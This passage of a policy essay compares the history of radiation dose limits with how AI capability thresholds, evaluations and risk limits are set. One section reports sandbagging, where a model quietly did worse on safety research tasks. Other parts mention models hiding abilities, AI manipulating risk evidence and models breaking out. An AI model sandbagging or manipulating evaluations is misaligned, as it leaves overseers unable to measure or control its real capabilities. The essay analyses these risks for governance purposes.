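*N* is the number of people who try, *L* is their chance of succeeding at the laboratory work, and *R* is their chance of succeeding at everything else, such as getting materials, avoiding the police and releasing the agent. An uplift study estimates how much a model raises *L*.

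Suppose a model raises *L* from 5% to 7%, an uplift of 1.4, and *R* is 10%. If ten people try each year, the expected number of attacks per year rises from 0.05 to 0.07, or from one in 20 years to one in about 14. If a thousand people try, it rises from five a year to seven. The uplift is the same in both cases, but the danger differs a hundredfold. Nobody has a good estimate of *N*, and the model may also increase it, since more people might try if they thought they could succeed.

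A question set gives less direct evidence of the harm, because the developer first has to guess how a score translates into *L*. Companies therefore settle for asking whether they can rule out that a model has reached a threshold.

### Tests that run out and models that hold back

Developers often justify a release by arguing that the risk is below some upper limit. A test cannot support that argument if the model does too well on it, as METR found with Mythos 5 in June. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* suggests testing models on problems that nobody has solved. Such tests would stay useful for longer, but a model might fail all of them and still be able to carry out an ordinary cyberattack.

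Scores also depend on the tools and effort that go into a test. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) compared ordinary agents with agents whose developers had worked hard on their tools and prompts. It forecast that by early 2026 the ordinary agents would solve 54% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, and the best agents 87%. If the danger threshold were 70%, a developer that tested its model with an ordinary agent would call it safe, even though a determined user could get the same model to score well above 70%.

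A model may also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that its models might have stronger hidden abilities than it believed. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had quietly done worse work on some safety research tasks. A developer can check for sandbagging by training a copy of the model to do well on the test. If the score jumps after very little training, the model probably already had the ability. But this works only for tasks whose answers the developer can check.

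The problem grows as AI systems do more of the research that the risk assessments depend on. Anthropic recommends that once a model passes the AI-research threshold, developers carefully consider whether AI systems have manipulated much of the key evidence.

### Time horizons, the nearest thing to a unit

METR's time horizon comes closest to a roentgen for AI. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it with 170 tasks. METR estimated how long each task takes a skilled person, ran AI models on the same tasks, and fitted a curve to each model's successes and failures. In a simple form, the curve is:

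*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*b*)

Here *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the time a skilled person needs, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon *h* is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that the longest horizon of any public model is about 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about one hour. They estimate that horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow roughly tenfold in a year.

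Hours have two advantages over percentages: the scale has no upper limit, and most people can picture a job that takes three days. A developer could write a threshold in hours without words like "significant". The threshold would also have to state a success rate, because the horizon depends heavily on it. For a model with a horizon of 27 hours and *b* equal to 1, the formula gives an 80% chance of success on tasks of 6.75 hours, and a 99% chance only on tasks of about 16 minutes. A hacker who can try again may need only a 50% success rate, but an attacker whom one mistake would expose needs a far more reliable model.

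The horizon is still a much less stable unit than the roentgen, though, because it depends on which tasks METR includes, while a roentgen stays the same size when measured with a new ionisation chamber. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that a new set of tasks changed the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89, which changes the rise over a year from tenfold to seventeenfold.

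The measurements are also imprecise for the most capable models, which are the ones that matter for thresholds. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), published in March, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks at the time, and for many of them it had only guessed how long a person would take. The harder tasks added since then should help, but timing each one properly requires paying skilled people for days of work.

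The time horizon covers only some kinds of work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes other tests that METR included in November because they call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A time horizon measured on software tasks is also very weak evidence of what models can do in biology.

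The horizon also does not carry over easily to ordinary office work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projected horizons with the ones OpenAI and Google found for work inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that gap must come from the projections, which Naam bases on another index, and not from METR's measurements. But a law that set a limit of, say, 40 hours would have to specify whose tasks should be used to measure the horizon.

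That other index comes from the research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score began rising about 90% faster in April 2024. METR's time horizons show a 40% acceleration starting that October. Both scales show progress speeding up in 2024, but only Epoch AI's shows the pace nearly doubling, a difference that matters for Anthropic's threshold for AI research.

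### Pretraining loss

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that laboratories adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and cross each limit only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Pretraining loss reflects how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. If the model typically gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one in eight, its "perplexity" is 8, and the loss is the logarithm of that number.

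In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied by publishing the company's own curve. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. By definition, loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn much of their skill at coding and science, so two models with the same loss can differ greatly in what they can do. Laboratories would also have to measure loss on the same text, or their figures would not be comparable. Loss is a little like the voltage of an X-ray tube, which matters a good deal and can be read exactly but does not determine the dose.

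### Training compute and the 10²⁶ line

Lawmakers wanted a measure they could use immediately, and they chose the number of operations used to train a model. The EU set its threshold at 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning.

These numbers quickly became outdated. Kaplan disclosed in December that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer, adds that this count includes reinforcement learning, so the later stages of training do not bring these models above that figure. A reply to the post points out that the statement covers "most" models and that the very largest may have used more.

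Most of Anthropic's 2026 models are therefore not frontier models under California's definition. If its largest models exceed the threshold, the company still has to publish a safety framework. The law also requires a report with each new frontier model, but that requirement would not cover the smaller models, even if one of them were the most capable in the world at some dangerous task.

Better algorithms reduce the computation needed to train a model of a given ability. Anthropic uses a threefold yearly gain as an illustration. At that rate, a developer could match a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train with about 4 × 10²⁴ operations (10²⁶ ÷ 3³) three years later. The newer model would fall below even the European threshold. To keep covering models of the same ability, a legislature would have to cut its threshold to a third of the previous value each year, and it would soon be regulating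 many small developers whose models threaten nobody.

Kaplan also reports that public estimates of the number of operations used for Claude models have usually been too high. Regulators who relied on outside estimates would have put some models on the wrong side of a compute threshold, so they need the developer's own records and a way to check them. backslashN worries about a larger consequence, that international agreements to watch the biggest computing clusters could miss dangerous models trained elsewhere. That worry seems justified if capable models keep getting cheaper to train. Compute thresholds can no longer substitute for measuring ability, but they can still serve as a first filter if lawmakers update them often and keep a way to bring in smaller models on other evidence.

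### What an agreed unit and calibration would add

Dangerous capability probably shouldn't be measured in a single unit, because skill at hacking and skill at biology may not rise together. Radiation protection also ended up with separate limits for X-rays and for radium in the body. Cyberattack skill would be the easiest to measure first, since testers can check the results and METR's method already suits software. The unit could be the time a skilled human attacker needs for the hardest intrusions that a model completes in half its attempts. Testers would turn off the model's safeguards and give it a standard set of tools and a fixed budget for each attempt.

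Calibration would need an independent body that keeps the tasks secret and holds a few older models as references. Before testing a new model, a developer would run the reference models and compare their scores with the published ones. If the developer's scores were lower, its tools or prompts would be too weak, and it would have to improve them before anyone trusted its result for the new model. Whenever the body changed the tasks, it could run the reference models on both the old and new sets. This would give a factor for converting between old and new scores, much as physicists could convert erythema doses into roentgens, so earlier results would stay comparable.

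Anthropic plans to provide some of the access this requires. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes bringing in evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk staff. The company has also begun to publish how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well it oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power. Those figures will be much more useful if other laboratories adopt the same definitions and the evaluators can publish what they find.

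Developers would also be tempted to train their models on tasks like those in the test, or to keep a model's measured capability just below a limit. Keeping the tasks secret and replacing them regularly would reduce both problems but not eliminate them.

An agreed unit would not reveal where catastrophe begins. Wintz had the roentgen but did not know at what dose cancer starts, and his limit was too high. The unit's main benefit came later, when researchers could connect the doses people had received with the diseases they developed. If developers had measured cyber ability on a common scale before the break-ins of 2026, another company could now check whether its own models fall in the same range as the ones that broke out.

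## Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Even if developers had a common unit for how capable a model is, and experience eventually showed how much harm models of that ability cause, someone would still have to decide how much harm to accept. The ICRP estimated in 1990 that a worker who receives 20 mSv a year for a whole career has an extra 3.8% risk of fatal cancer. Epidemiologists may revise that figure, but they can't determine whether a 3.8% risk is too high, because that depends on what the worker gets in return, who else benefits and what it would cost to reduce the dose.

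Before the Second World War, committees hardly had to face this question, because they believed that doses within their limits caused no detectable harm. Once geneticists concluded that no dose was safe, a committee that set a limit was also deciding how much harm to accept.

### The argument in Handbook 59

Failla's subcommittee set out its reasoning in Handbook 59, which the National Bureau of Standards issued in 1954. It started from the facts that everyone receives some unavoidable natural radiation from the ground and from space, and that much larger doses definitely injure people. The old American limit of 0.1 r a day lay between these levels and had seemed safe so far.

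The subcommittee then pointed out that it could not have promised absolute safety even at half or a tenth of this dose, because nobody had followed people through a lifetime at any of these doses. Any practical limit therefore carried some risk. The subcommittee concluded that the risk should be small enough for the average person to accept readily, meaning about the same as in ordinary jobs without radiation. It could not calculate the risk at any dose, so it chose limits it was confident would meet this standard.

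It also argued that radiation risk resembles the everyday risks people already accept. Some people are much more sensitive to radiation than others, but no test could identify them in advance, so every worker had, in effect, the same chance of escaping injury.

The resulting definition of a permissible dose combines a factual question with a value judgement. A permissible dose is one that is not expected to cause "appreciable bodily injury" at any time in a person's life. An injury is appreciable if the average person would object to it or if competent medical authorities would consider it harmful. Geneticists and radiologists can investigate whether a dose changes the blood, but they have no special knowledge of what the average person would object to.

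### Was radiation work as safe as ordinary work?

In 1977 the ICRP counted an industry as safe if, on average, work killed no more than one in 10,000 workers a year. The table shows how many fatal cancers a single year's dose would eventually cause among 10,000 workers, using the risk estimates of 1977 and 1990.

| Dose in the year | Deaths per 10,000, 1977 estimate | Deaths per 10,000, 1990 estimate |
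|---|---|---|
| 150 mSv (the 1950 limit) | 19 | 60 |
| 50 mSv (the 1958 limit) | 6 | 20 |
| 20 mSv (the 1990 limit) | 2.5 | 8 |
| 5 mSv (a typical average in 1977) | 0.6 | 2 |

The subcommittee's confidence was misplaced. By the 1990 estimate, someone who received the full dose the subcommittee allowed ran about 60 times the risk of a worker in a safe industry, and someone who received a tenth of that dose ran six times the risk.

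The ICRP's own comparison looked better because it compared averages. Where employers followed its recommendations, workers typically received about 5 mSv a year, a tenth of the limit. At the 1977 risk estimate, that made their work as safe as work in a safe industry. The ICRP warned that the comparison would no longer hold if employers planned the work so that many people came close to the limit.

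The result also depends on whether one counts deaths or lost time. The ICRP estimated that a worker killed in an accident loses about 30 years of life, and that non-fatal accidents in the same industries take away about as much working time again. It put the loss from a cancer caused by radiation at about 10 years, because the disease appears late. On those figures, accidents in a safe industry take away 60 years per 10,000 workers each year. The same number of radiation workers, each receiving 5 mSv a year, lose 20 years, even at the higher 1990 risk estimate. Their work causes twice as many deaths as a safe industry but a third as many lost years.

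In its *Statement from the 1978 Stockholm Meeting* (1978), the ICRP explained that it used one limit for workers of every age and both sexes, based on average risks. This weakens the argument that everyone has the same chance of escaping injury, because some of the differences between people were already known. In 1980 the ICRP acknowledged that it had deliberately left out non-fatal cancers, because it was comparing deaths with deaths. It had also left out inherited harm after the first two generations. Including that harm would have raised its total risk estimate for the public by about a quarter.

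Even a fair comparison of risks would not settle whether workers should accept them. A roofer and a radiographer may run the same risk but differ in pay, knowledge of the danger and chances of finding other work. *Acceptable risks*, a thesis on the nuclear industry, treats acceptability as a social judgement about how necessary an occupation is, a judgement that technical estimates of costs and benefits cannot settle.

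### Is harm late in life easier to accept?

The subcommittee argued that radiation risk was in one respect much more acceptable than other risks, because any harm would appear only very late in life. It cited radiologists who had clearly received too much radiation and eventually died of anaemia or leukaemia, but who had seemed well until a final illness that was usually short.

This argument has some merit. Most people would rather die of cancer at 75 than in an accident at 35, and the ICRP's figures of 10 and 30 years reflect the same preference. But the claim was not true of every radiation cancer, since leukaemia can appear a couple of years after exposure. A worker who feels well for decades also has no warning that would prompt a change of job. Delay may make each death less bad, but it is a poor reason for choosing a higher limit, because a committee that sets the limit too high will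 not find out until many more people have received the dose, as happened with solid tumours between 1966 and 1990.

The subcommittee made an exception for inherited damage. It recognised that people found the fear of harming their children harder to accept than a risk to themselves.

### The warning against lowering limits repeatedly

Protection committees had tended to treat any detectable biological change as harmful. The subcommittee thought this was sensible while nobody knew better, but it was concerned that as better instruments revealed ever smaller changes, a committee that treated each one as an injury might keep lowering the limit for reasons that later turned out to be wrong. It recommended judging instead whether a slight change was likely to affect a person's health.

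The limits did fall repeatedly, and the warning was partly right about why. The genetic argument for the 1958 cut soon weakened, but even the lower limit proved too high once researchers had counted the solid cancers. The 1990 cut was based on data on deaths and corrected dose estimates rather than on better instruments.

The warning is sound as a rule for judging evidence, because a measurable change need not be an injury. But it would have been a poor guide to whether the limits would rise or fall. The greater danger was that committees would overlook a serious harm, as Wintz had overlooked cancer. AI developers can make either mistake. A model that scores higher on a biology test may be no more useful to a real attacker, and a model may have a dangerous ability that no test covers.

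### Justification, ALARA and individual limits

The ICRP's 1977 recommendations rest on three principles:

- **Justification.** Nobody should adopt a practice that exposes people to radiation unless it does more good than harm.
- **ALARA.** People should keep exposures as low as reasonably achievable, taking economic and social factors into account.
- **Individual limits.** No worker or member of the public should receive more than a stated dose.

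*The Optimisation of Radiological Protection* (2005), a draft the ICRP released for comment, explains why the ICRP stopped relying on a dose limit alone. A limit can prevent burns but cannot remove the risk of cancer, which may begin with the smallest dose. In 1950 the ICRP therefore recommended reducing exposures to the "lowest possible level".

Taken literally, that would have ended the use of X-rays. The ICRP changed the wording to "as low as practicable" in 1959 and "as low as is readily achievable" in 1966, when it also mentioned economic and social considerations. In 1973 it replaced "readily" with "reasonably" and said an employer should reduce doses until the next reduction would cost as much as it was worth.

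Suppose 20 workers each receive half a rem a year, a total of 10 person-rem. One shield costs $12,000 a year and prevents 6 person-rem, or $2,000 per person-rem. A second shield costs $20,000 a year and prevents 2 more, or $10,000 per person-rem. Under the American guideline of $5,200 per person-rem, the employer should install the first shield but not the second.

This calculation would give the same answer if two workers each received 5 rem and the other 18 received nothing. Relying on it is efficient but may be unfair, so the ICRP also needs a limit for each person. In *Ethical Problems in Radiation Protection*, Shrader-Frechette and Persson list the main ethical choices in the field, including those between equity and efficiency and between the consent of those affected and decisions by management. In the 2005 draft, the ICRP wanted employers to consider how doses were distributed among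 people as well as the total dose.

An exposure must be justified before either calculation is made. From the 1920s to the 1950s, many shoe shops X-rayed customers' feet to help sell shoes. However low the dose, this exposed customers to radiation for almost no benefit.

With all three principles in place, the limit has a more modest role. The ICRP wrote in 1977 that the limit should not be regarded as a line between safety and danger. If a worker's dose slightly exceeds it, the employer's loss of control over the source is usually a more important finding than the extra dose.

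### What ALARA would ask of an AI developer

Under a typical safety framework, a model that its developer judges to be below the biology threshold does not need that threshold's special safeguards. But a model just below OpenAI's High level may still help some attackers, much as a radiation dose just below the limit may still cause some cancers. ALARA would require the developer to add any safeguard whose benefit justified its cost.

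The developer could not do the calculation as an employer does, because nobody can tell whether the yearly chance that its model contributes to a disaster is closer to one in 100,000 or one in 1,000. Suppose the disaster would do $100 billion of damage, and extra monitoring would halve the chance of it for $5 million a year. At one in 100,000, the monitoring prevents an average of $500,000 of damage a year and is not worth buying. At one in 1,000, it prevents an average of $50 million a year, ten times its cost.

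ALARA can still be useful without such figures. A developer could list the precautions it considered for a model below the threshold, such as keeping records of flagged requests or restricting which employees can use a version without safeguards. It would adopt those with minor drawbacks and give reasons for rejecting the others. The drawbacks would include expense and any loss of useful help to legitimate users.

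An outside reviewer could check whether the developer had looked seriously for improvements. The ICRP's 2005 draft gives radiation regulators a similar role. They examine an operator's procedures and judgements instead of prescribing the result in each case, unless the operator has broken a rule. This works only if the reviewer can see the options the developer rejected, since otherwise the developer can call almost any improvement unreasonable. ALARA would also need a check against demanding too much, because American nuclear companies complain that they cannot tell when they have done enough.

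Justification would be a bigger change because it requires judging whether a model's benefit is worth the risk at all, and to whom. Current safety frameworks mostly cover whether the model is safe enough to develop or release. A company that uses a powerful model only for its own research may gain a great deal while the public bears much of the risk.

### The committees that set the radiation limits

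Before the war, the international committee consisted of physicists and a few doctors. It met for one day every three years during the international radiology congresses, which also paid for its work. The committee could only advise, so its limits became binding when a government or an employer adopted them.

In 1934 the committee came under political pressure. The Swiss hosts of that year's congress insisted on four of the eleven seats, and the German authorities replaced a Jewish member. The committee responded by taking control of its own membership.

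After the war, Lauriston Taylor and Rolf Sievert were the only members left from the international committees on radiation protection and radiation units. Taylor reorganised both committees on the model of the American protection committee, which he chaired from its foundation until 1977 (Dimitrokali and Rentetzi, 2025, *Lauriston Taylor*). He also worked for the National Bureau of Standards, a government agency, until the mid-1960s. He served on at least 75 committees of 37 organisations and maintained that these roles did not conflict.

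There is a good case that the committees protected their scientific judgement by choosing their own members. Few people understood radiation measurement in the 1930s, and the events of 1934 showed what governments might do with the power to appoint members. Because the committees could only advise, they had to persuade people with evidence. Many of the doctors also worked with X-rays, so they ran the risk themselves. The committees also tightened limits in 1948 and 1990, although this made work harder for people who used radiation.

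These committees can be criticised for whom they left out. The National Bureau of Standards handbook lists twelve organisations on the American committee in 1954: five medical or radiological societies, a group representing electrical manufacturers, three branches of the armed forces, the Atomic Energy Commission, the Public Health Service and the Bureau itself. No trade union or patients' group had a seat. The members of the 1941 radium committee had at least tried to imagine the risk to their own wives and daughters, but none of the nine was a dial painter.

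From the late 1960s, critics accused the American and international committees of putting the nuclear industry's interests first. They pointed to the committees' overlapping memberships and called Taylor "the leading hat wearer of them all". Taylor replied that the scientists' integrity would keep them from serving questionable interests. Dimitrokali and Rentetzi object that radiation limits always involved social and political questions too. They report the accusation but don't identify a limit that the members relaxed to please the industry.

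Taylor's reply would be a fair answer to a charge of dishonesty, but the committees could have been honest and still favoured the users of radiation. A radiologist who sees every day how X-rays help patients may sincerely think a small risk worth taking, while a patient or a technician might weigh the same risk differently.

Patients were especially dependent on the profession's judgement, because the ICRP's numerical limits did not apply to them. In 1977 the ICRP reasoned that a patient benefits directly from an examination and may therefore accept a much higher risk than a worker. That is sensible if the patient needs the X-ray, but it leaves the doctor to decide whether they do.

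The treatment of women is the most serious part of the case. Klos and Rentetzi date specific advice on pregnancy to 1965 and attribute the delay more to scientific disputes and institutional caution than to ignorance. They also describe a 1930 German textbook for X-ray technicians that assumed the assistant was a woman but did not mention risks to pregnancy or fertility. In 1938, when Germany was short of technicians, a Nazi party newspaper recommended the job to women and played down the dangers.

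One of Klos and Rentetzi's examples is less convincing. In 1958 Karl Morgan of the ICRP called it "a bit ridiculous" to allow the eyes three times as much exposure as the reproductive organs and the rest of the body. Klos and Rentetzi see in this period a greater concern for eyes than for reproduction. But the reproductive organs already had the stricter limit, and Morgan seems to have been asking for better protection of the eyes. The evidence about pregnancy is stronger, because a limit adequate for an adult's reproductive organs may not be adequate for a fetus.

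On balance, the committees' independence helped them estimate harm. But it gave them no special authority to decide how much harm other people should bear, and because they chose their own members, they could easily leave those people out.

### Who decides for AI

Most AI developers decide both questions themselves when they write and apply their own thresholds. Radiologists had similar freedom before 1928, but they were often the first people injured.

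Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its unilateral commitment to pause shows how much a company can decide alone. Anthropic argued that the world may be less safe if only the careful developer stops. That argument depends on a prediction that rivals would carry on and take less care. It also depends on a value judgement that it is acceptable for a company to create a serious risk if someone else would otherwise create a larger one.

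The prediction may be right, but several companies can make the same argument at once, each believing it is the careful one, and then none of them stops. A limit that applies to everyone avoids this problem. A hospital that obeys a dose limit does not lose patients to a less careful rival, because the rival must obey it too.

In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organised a public statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision. By 24 November they had counted more than 1,000 signatures. The signatures show that many informed people reject a judgement that Anthropic made on everyone's behalf. They do not show that a unilateral pause would have made the world safer. The signatories probably would not agree on a threshold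 either, because they ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster.

Governments have begun to take some of this authority. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers, powers the radiation committees never had. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

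The AI Act, as quoted by Koessler and colleagues, requires measures against systemic risk to be proportionate to the risks, taking account of their severity and probability. It does not specify what probability of a given disaster is too high, so the Commission still has no numerical limit to enforce. Either the developer or the Commission has to decide on one.

### Deriving capability thresholds from a risk threshold

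Koessler and colleagues propose a way to separate the two decisions. Someone first sets a risk threshold on society's behalf. Analysts then map how a model could cause harm and set the capability threshold at the level of ability that would push the risk over the risk threshold. They also choose safeguards that should bring the risk back down. Developers would still mainly test for capabilities day to day. American nuclear regulators similarly use risk thresholds to decide which safety measures are adequate.

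As an illustration, the paper imagines a company that accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon with a model's help. Suppose a regulator adopted that figure as an absolute increase in the yearly chance. If *N* people try each year, each succeeds with probability *p* without AI, and the model multiplies that probability by *u*, then for small probabilities the limit is:

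*N* × *p* × (*u* − 1) = 0.0001

The largest permitted uplift depends heavily on *N* and *p*:

| Attempts a year | Chance of success without AI | Largest permitted uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 2 times |
| 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 times |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1.01 times |

One can also run the calculation backwards, starting from an accepted uplift. Anthropic judged in 2025 that an uplift of up to 2.8 times was acceptable for Claude Opus 4. If that uplift in written plans carried over to real attacks, anyone who accepted both that figure and the 0.01% limit would have to believe that people without AI succeed no more than about once in 18,000 years. Anthropic never adopted that limit, so this does not show that 2.8 was wrong.

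The main objection, which Koessler and colleagues accept, is that nobody can yet estimate these probabilities reliably. No uplift trial could distinguish 1.01 from 1.1, and nobody has a good count of attempts. A developer that wants to release a model also has a reason to choose low estimates. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that, for now, risk thresholds inform but not determine decisions about capability thresholds.

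If a threshold rests on even a rough calculation, rather than only a description in words, a company that raised the permitted uplift from 2 to 3 would have to explain whether it now thought attacks less likely or was willing to accept more of them. Outside experts could check a claim that attacks were less likely. Accepting more attacks would increase the risk to the public, and a company should not make that decision alone.

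Other industries have written such judgements into their rules. British nuclear regulators treat a member of the public's yearly risk of death from a plant as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter risk thresholds near schools, hospitals and prisons, a protection for vulnerable people that the early radiation limits lacked.

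Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice to set risk thresholds for AI. A regulator would have to decide how to weigh benefits against harms, how much safeguards may cost, and how cautious to be when the estimates are poor. Koessler and colleagues suggest consulting the public, and cite the American nuclear regulator's work in 1983 as an example.

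## Where AI differs from radiation

Koessler and colleagues take their method from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and people who work on AI disagree about how much they can learn from those industries. The same doubts apply to borrowing from the early radiation committees. Some differences between radiation and AI make a method useless for AI, while others only make it less accurate.

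### The debate over safety analogies

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. Many concern weapons and treaties, but a newer group covers how regulators keep nuclear power safe. Critics of the comparison point out that AI is software, so inspectors cannot track it as they track uranium. They add that private companies lead its development, that it changes faster than institutions can respond, and that countries do not agree about its risks as they did about the bomb's after Hiroshima.

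Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful without a close match, for example by showing that a policy that worked for nuclear technology would fail for AI. The review also repeats the warning that nobody can check what would have followed from a different decision, because history happened only once. This warning applies to radiation limits as well.

In *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, Özcan defends borrowing more directly. In nuclear energy, aviation, food and medicines, a government agency commonly defines the acceptable risk, the company has to show that its product meets the standard, and inspectors check again later. AI companies mostly set their own limits and check themselves. The differences critics list barely weaken this argument, because aircraft and medicines also have little in common, yet the same arrangement works for both.

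*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) considers nuclear energy the closest parallel to AI among the industries it examines, because both technologies could cause a catastrophe. It also draws a warning from Japan, where the people responsible for nuclear safety before the 2011 Fukushima disaster followed formal procedures but overlooked "uncomfortable knowledge". An AI developer could likewise complete every step in its framework and still miss the danger.

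In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) accuse AI developers of "safety revisionism", by which they mean changing the meaning of established terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" so that weak evidence appears to meet a strict standard. They write mainly about military AI and want developers to specify exactly what a system is for. That demand is reasonable for a system that selects targets, but it is much harder to meet for a general-purpose model, because users choose the tasks.

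### Dose and capability

A radiation dose describes exposure that has already happened, whereas an AI capability is something a model could do if somebody used it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* contrasts a chemical spill, which leads fairly directly to illness, with AI risks, which may depend on a model's abilities or on a field of knowledge.

An AI model's capability is more like the voltage of an X-ray tube than like a dose, because the harm a tube does also depends on shielding and distance. A weak tube made Dudley's hair fall out when it was half an inch from his scalp, but even a powerful one harms nobody behind enough lead. The international recommendations of 1928 required thicker lead at higher voltages, and an AI safety framework similarly requires stronger safeguards for more capable models. But Wintz could calculate how much lead would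 cut the radiation to a tenth, and nobody has such a formula for filters and identity checks.

Regulators in other fields deal with long chains of cause and effect. For medical devices, the same paper explains, the US Food and Drug Administration considers how likely a device is to malfunction, how likely it is to harm the patient, and how many patients are exposed. A similar calculation for an AI model might run as follows:

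- 10,000 people a year ask a model for help with a serious cyberattack.
- The filters fail for one in 100 of them, which leaves 100 attacks.
- One attack in ten gets past the target's defences, so ten succeed.

If defenders use the same model as the attackers to repair their software, and only one attack in 50 then gets through, the number of successes among 100 attacks falls to two, even though the model's capability has not changed.

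*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that risk arises when the parts of a particular system interact, and that asking about risk "from AI" in itself is a mistake. It rejects the common assumption that AI is too new for traditional safety methods. One of its examples is the campaigner Ralph Nader, who turned an argument about speed limits into one about everyone responsible for making cars safe.

Filters and identity checks can limit harm in everyday use, but a thief who steals a model's weights can run the model without them. The damage then depends on what the model can do and how well the thief's targets can defend themselves. A developer therefore still needs a capability threshold, though it is only a rough guide to harm.

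Because of this difference, AI developers cannot directly copy Mutscheller's method. He measured the radiation dose that healthy staff received and made it the limit. The equivalent for AI would be to set the limit at the capability of a model that did no harm, but the absence of harm also depended on who used the model and how well potential targets were defended.

### Single disasters

Radiation injured people one at a time, so doctors could learn from each case before the next. The worst AI harms, such as an engineered pandemic or a model that escapes human control, might come as a single event with no earlier cases to learn from.

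We can learn little about the risk of a rare disaster from a few years without one. If the yearly chance of a disaster is one in 1,000, the chance of ten years without one is 99%. If the yearly chance is one in 100, it is still 90%. After ten years without a disaster, nobody could tell from the record whether the risk was acceptable or ten times too high. The 1941 radium committee's method would not work here, because it relied on comparing people with different amounts of radium in their bodies and seeing who was ill.

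Fraud and many kinds of cyberattack are common enough for yearly counts to reveal a real increase. If there are about 100 serious intrusions of some kind a year, chance typically moves the total by about ten, so a rise to 140 would almost certainly have a cause other than chance. Investigators would still have to work out whether that cause was AI. Participants in the OECD discussion warned against applying one standard to every danger because cybercrime is well established, while the risks from models acting on their own are newer. A developer can use counts for cybercrime but has to rely on precaution for the newer risks.

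In 2023 hundreds of prominent people in AI signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. CISAC's *Today's AI Threat*, an essay from a security research centre at Stanford University, objects to picturing the threat as a single disaster. It calls the comparison with a sudden nuclear attack misleadingly simple and compares today's threat to nuclear winter instead. It also warns that thinking in terms of a sudden attack could repeat the all-or-nothing attitudes of the arms race.

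If AI harm builds up slowly, people will have more chance to learn from it, but they may not recognise it. With radiation, more than 30 years passed between the first reports of leukaemia in X-ray workers and March's comparison of leukaemia among radiologists and other doctors.

Even common harms are hard to count without a clear definition. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) compares AI developers with the organisations behind the Challenger space shuttle disaster, the Three Mile Island reactor accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Normalization of deviance means gradually accepting a warning sign because nothing terrible has followed it. The paper acknowledges that AI failures are more diffuse and harder to measure, and that it is often unclear whether a model's behaviour is an anomaly at all. Frei, by contrast, did not need a definition to know that his hand was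 burned. To address this ambiguity in AI, one of the works in Hatz's review recommends that developers decide in advance which events they will report.

The same paper reports that companies have revised their safety policies and that safety researchers have left. It concludes that nobody can yet tell whether standards are slipping or the companies are learning under difficult conditions.

### Fallout and inherited mutations

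Radiation could also harm whole populations irreversibly. Fallout from bomb tests reached people all over the world who had not agreed to it and could not avoid it. Governments could not recover the fallout once it had spread, and the strontium-90 in it takes about 29 years to lose half its radioactivity.

Suppose fallout gave each of three billion people a dose of 0.1 mSv. At 5% per sievert, each person's extra risk of fatal cancer would be one in 200,000, too small for anyone to notice. Under the linear model, 15,000 people would still die, and no doctor could identify which deaths the fallout had caused. Dose limits for individual workers could not prevent this kind of harm. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, which addressed the source of the fallout.

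In 1956, American geneticists set a limit of 50 r for any individual and a lower limit of 10 r for the population average. They needed the population limit because the individual limit could not protect later generations from inherited mutations. If everyone had received 40 r, nobody would have exceeded the individual limit, but the average would have been four times the population limit. AI developers can together create the same problem even if each keeps to its own threshold, and a limit on the total would address it.

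The geneticists also acted before anyone had demonstrated inherited damage in people. That is a useful precedent for AI, where nobody wants to wait for the first catastrophe. But the geneticists could measure inherited damage in flies and mice. AI developers can test whether a model can break out of a closed environment, but they have no small-scale society in which to measure the harm that might follow.

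### Attackers and models that recognise tests

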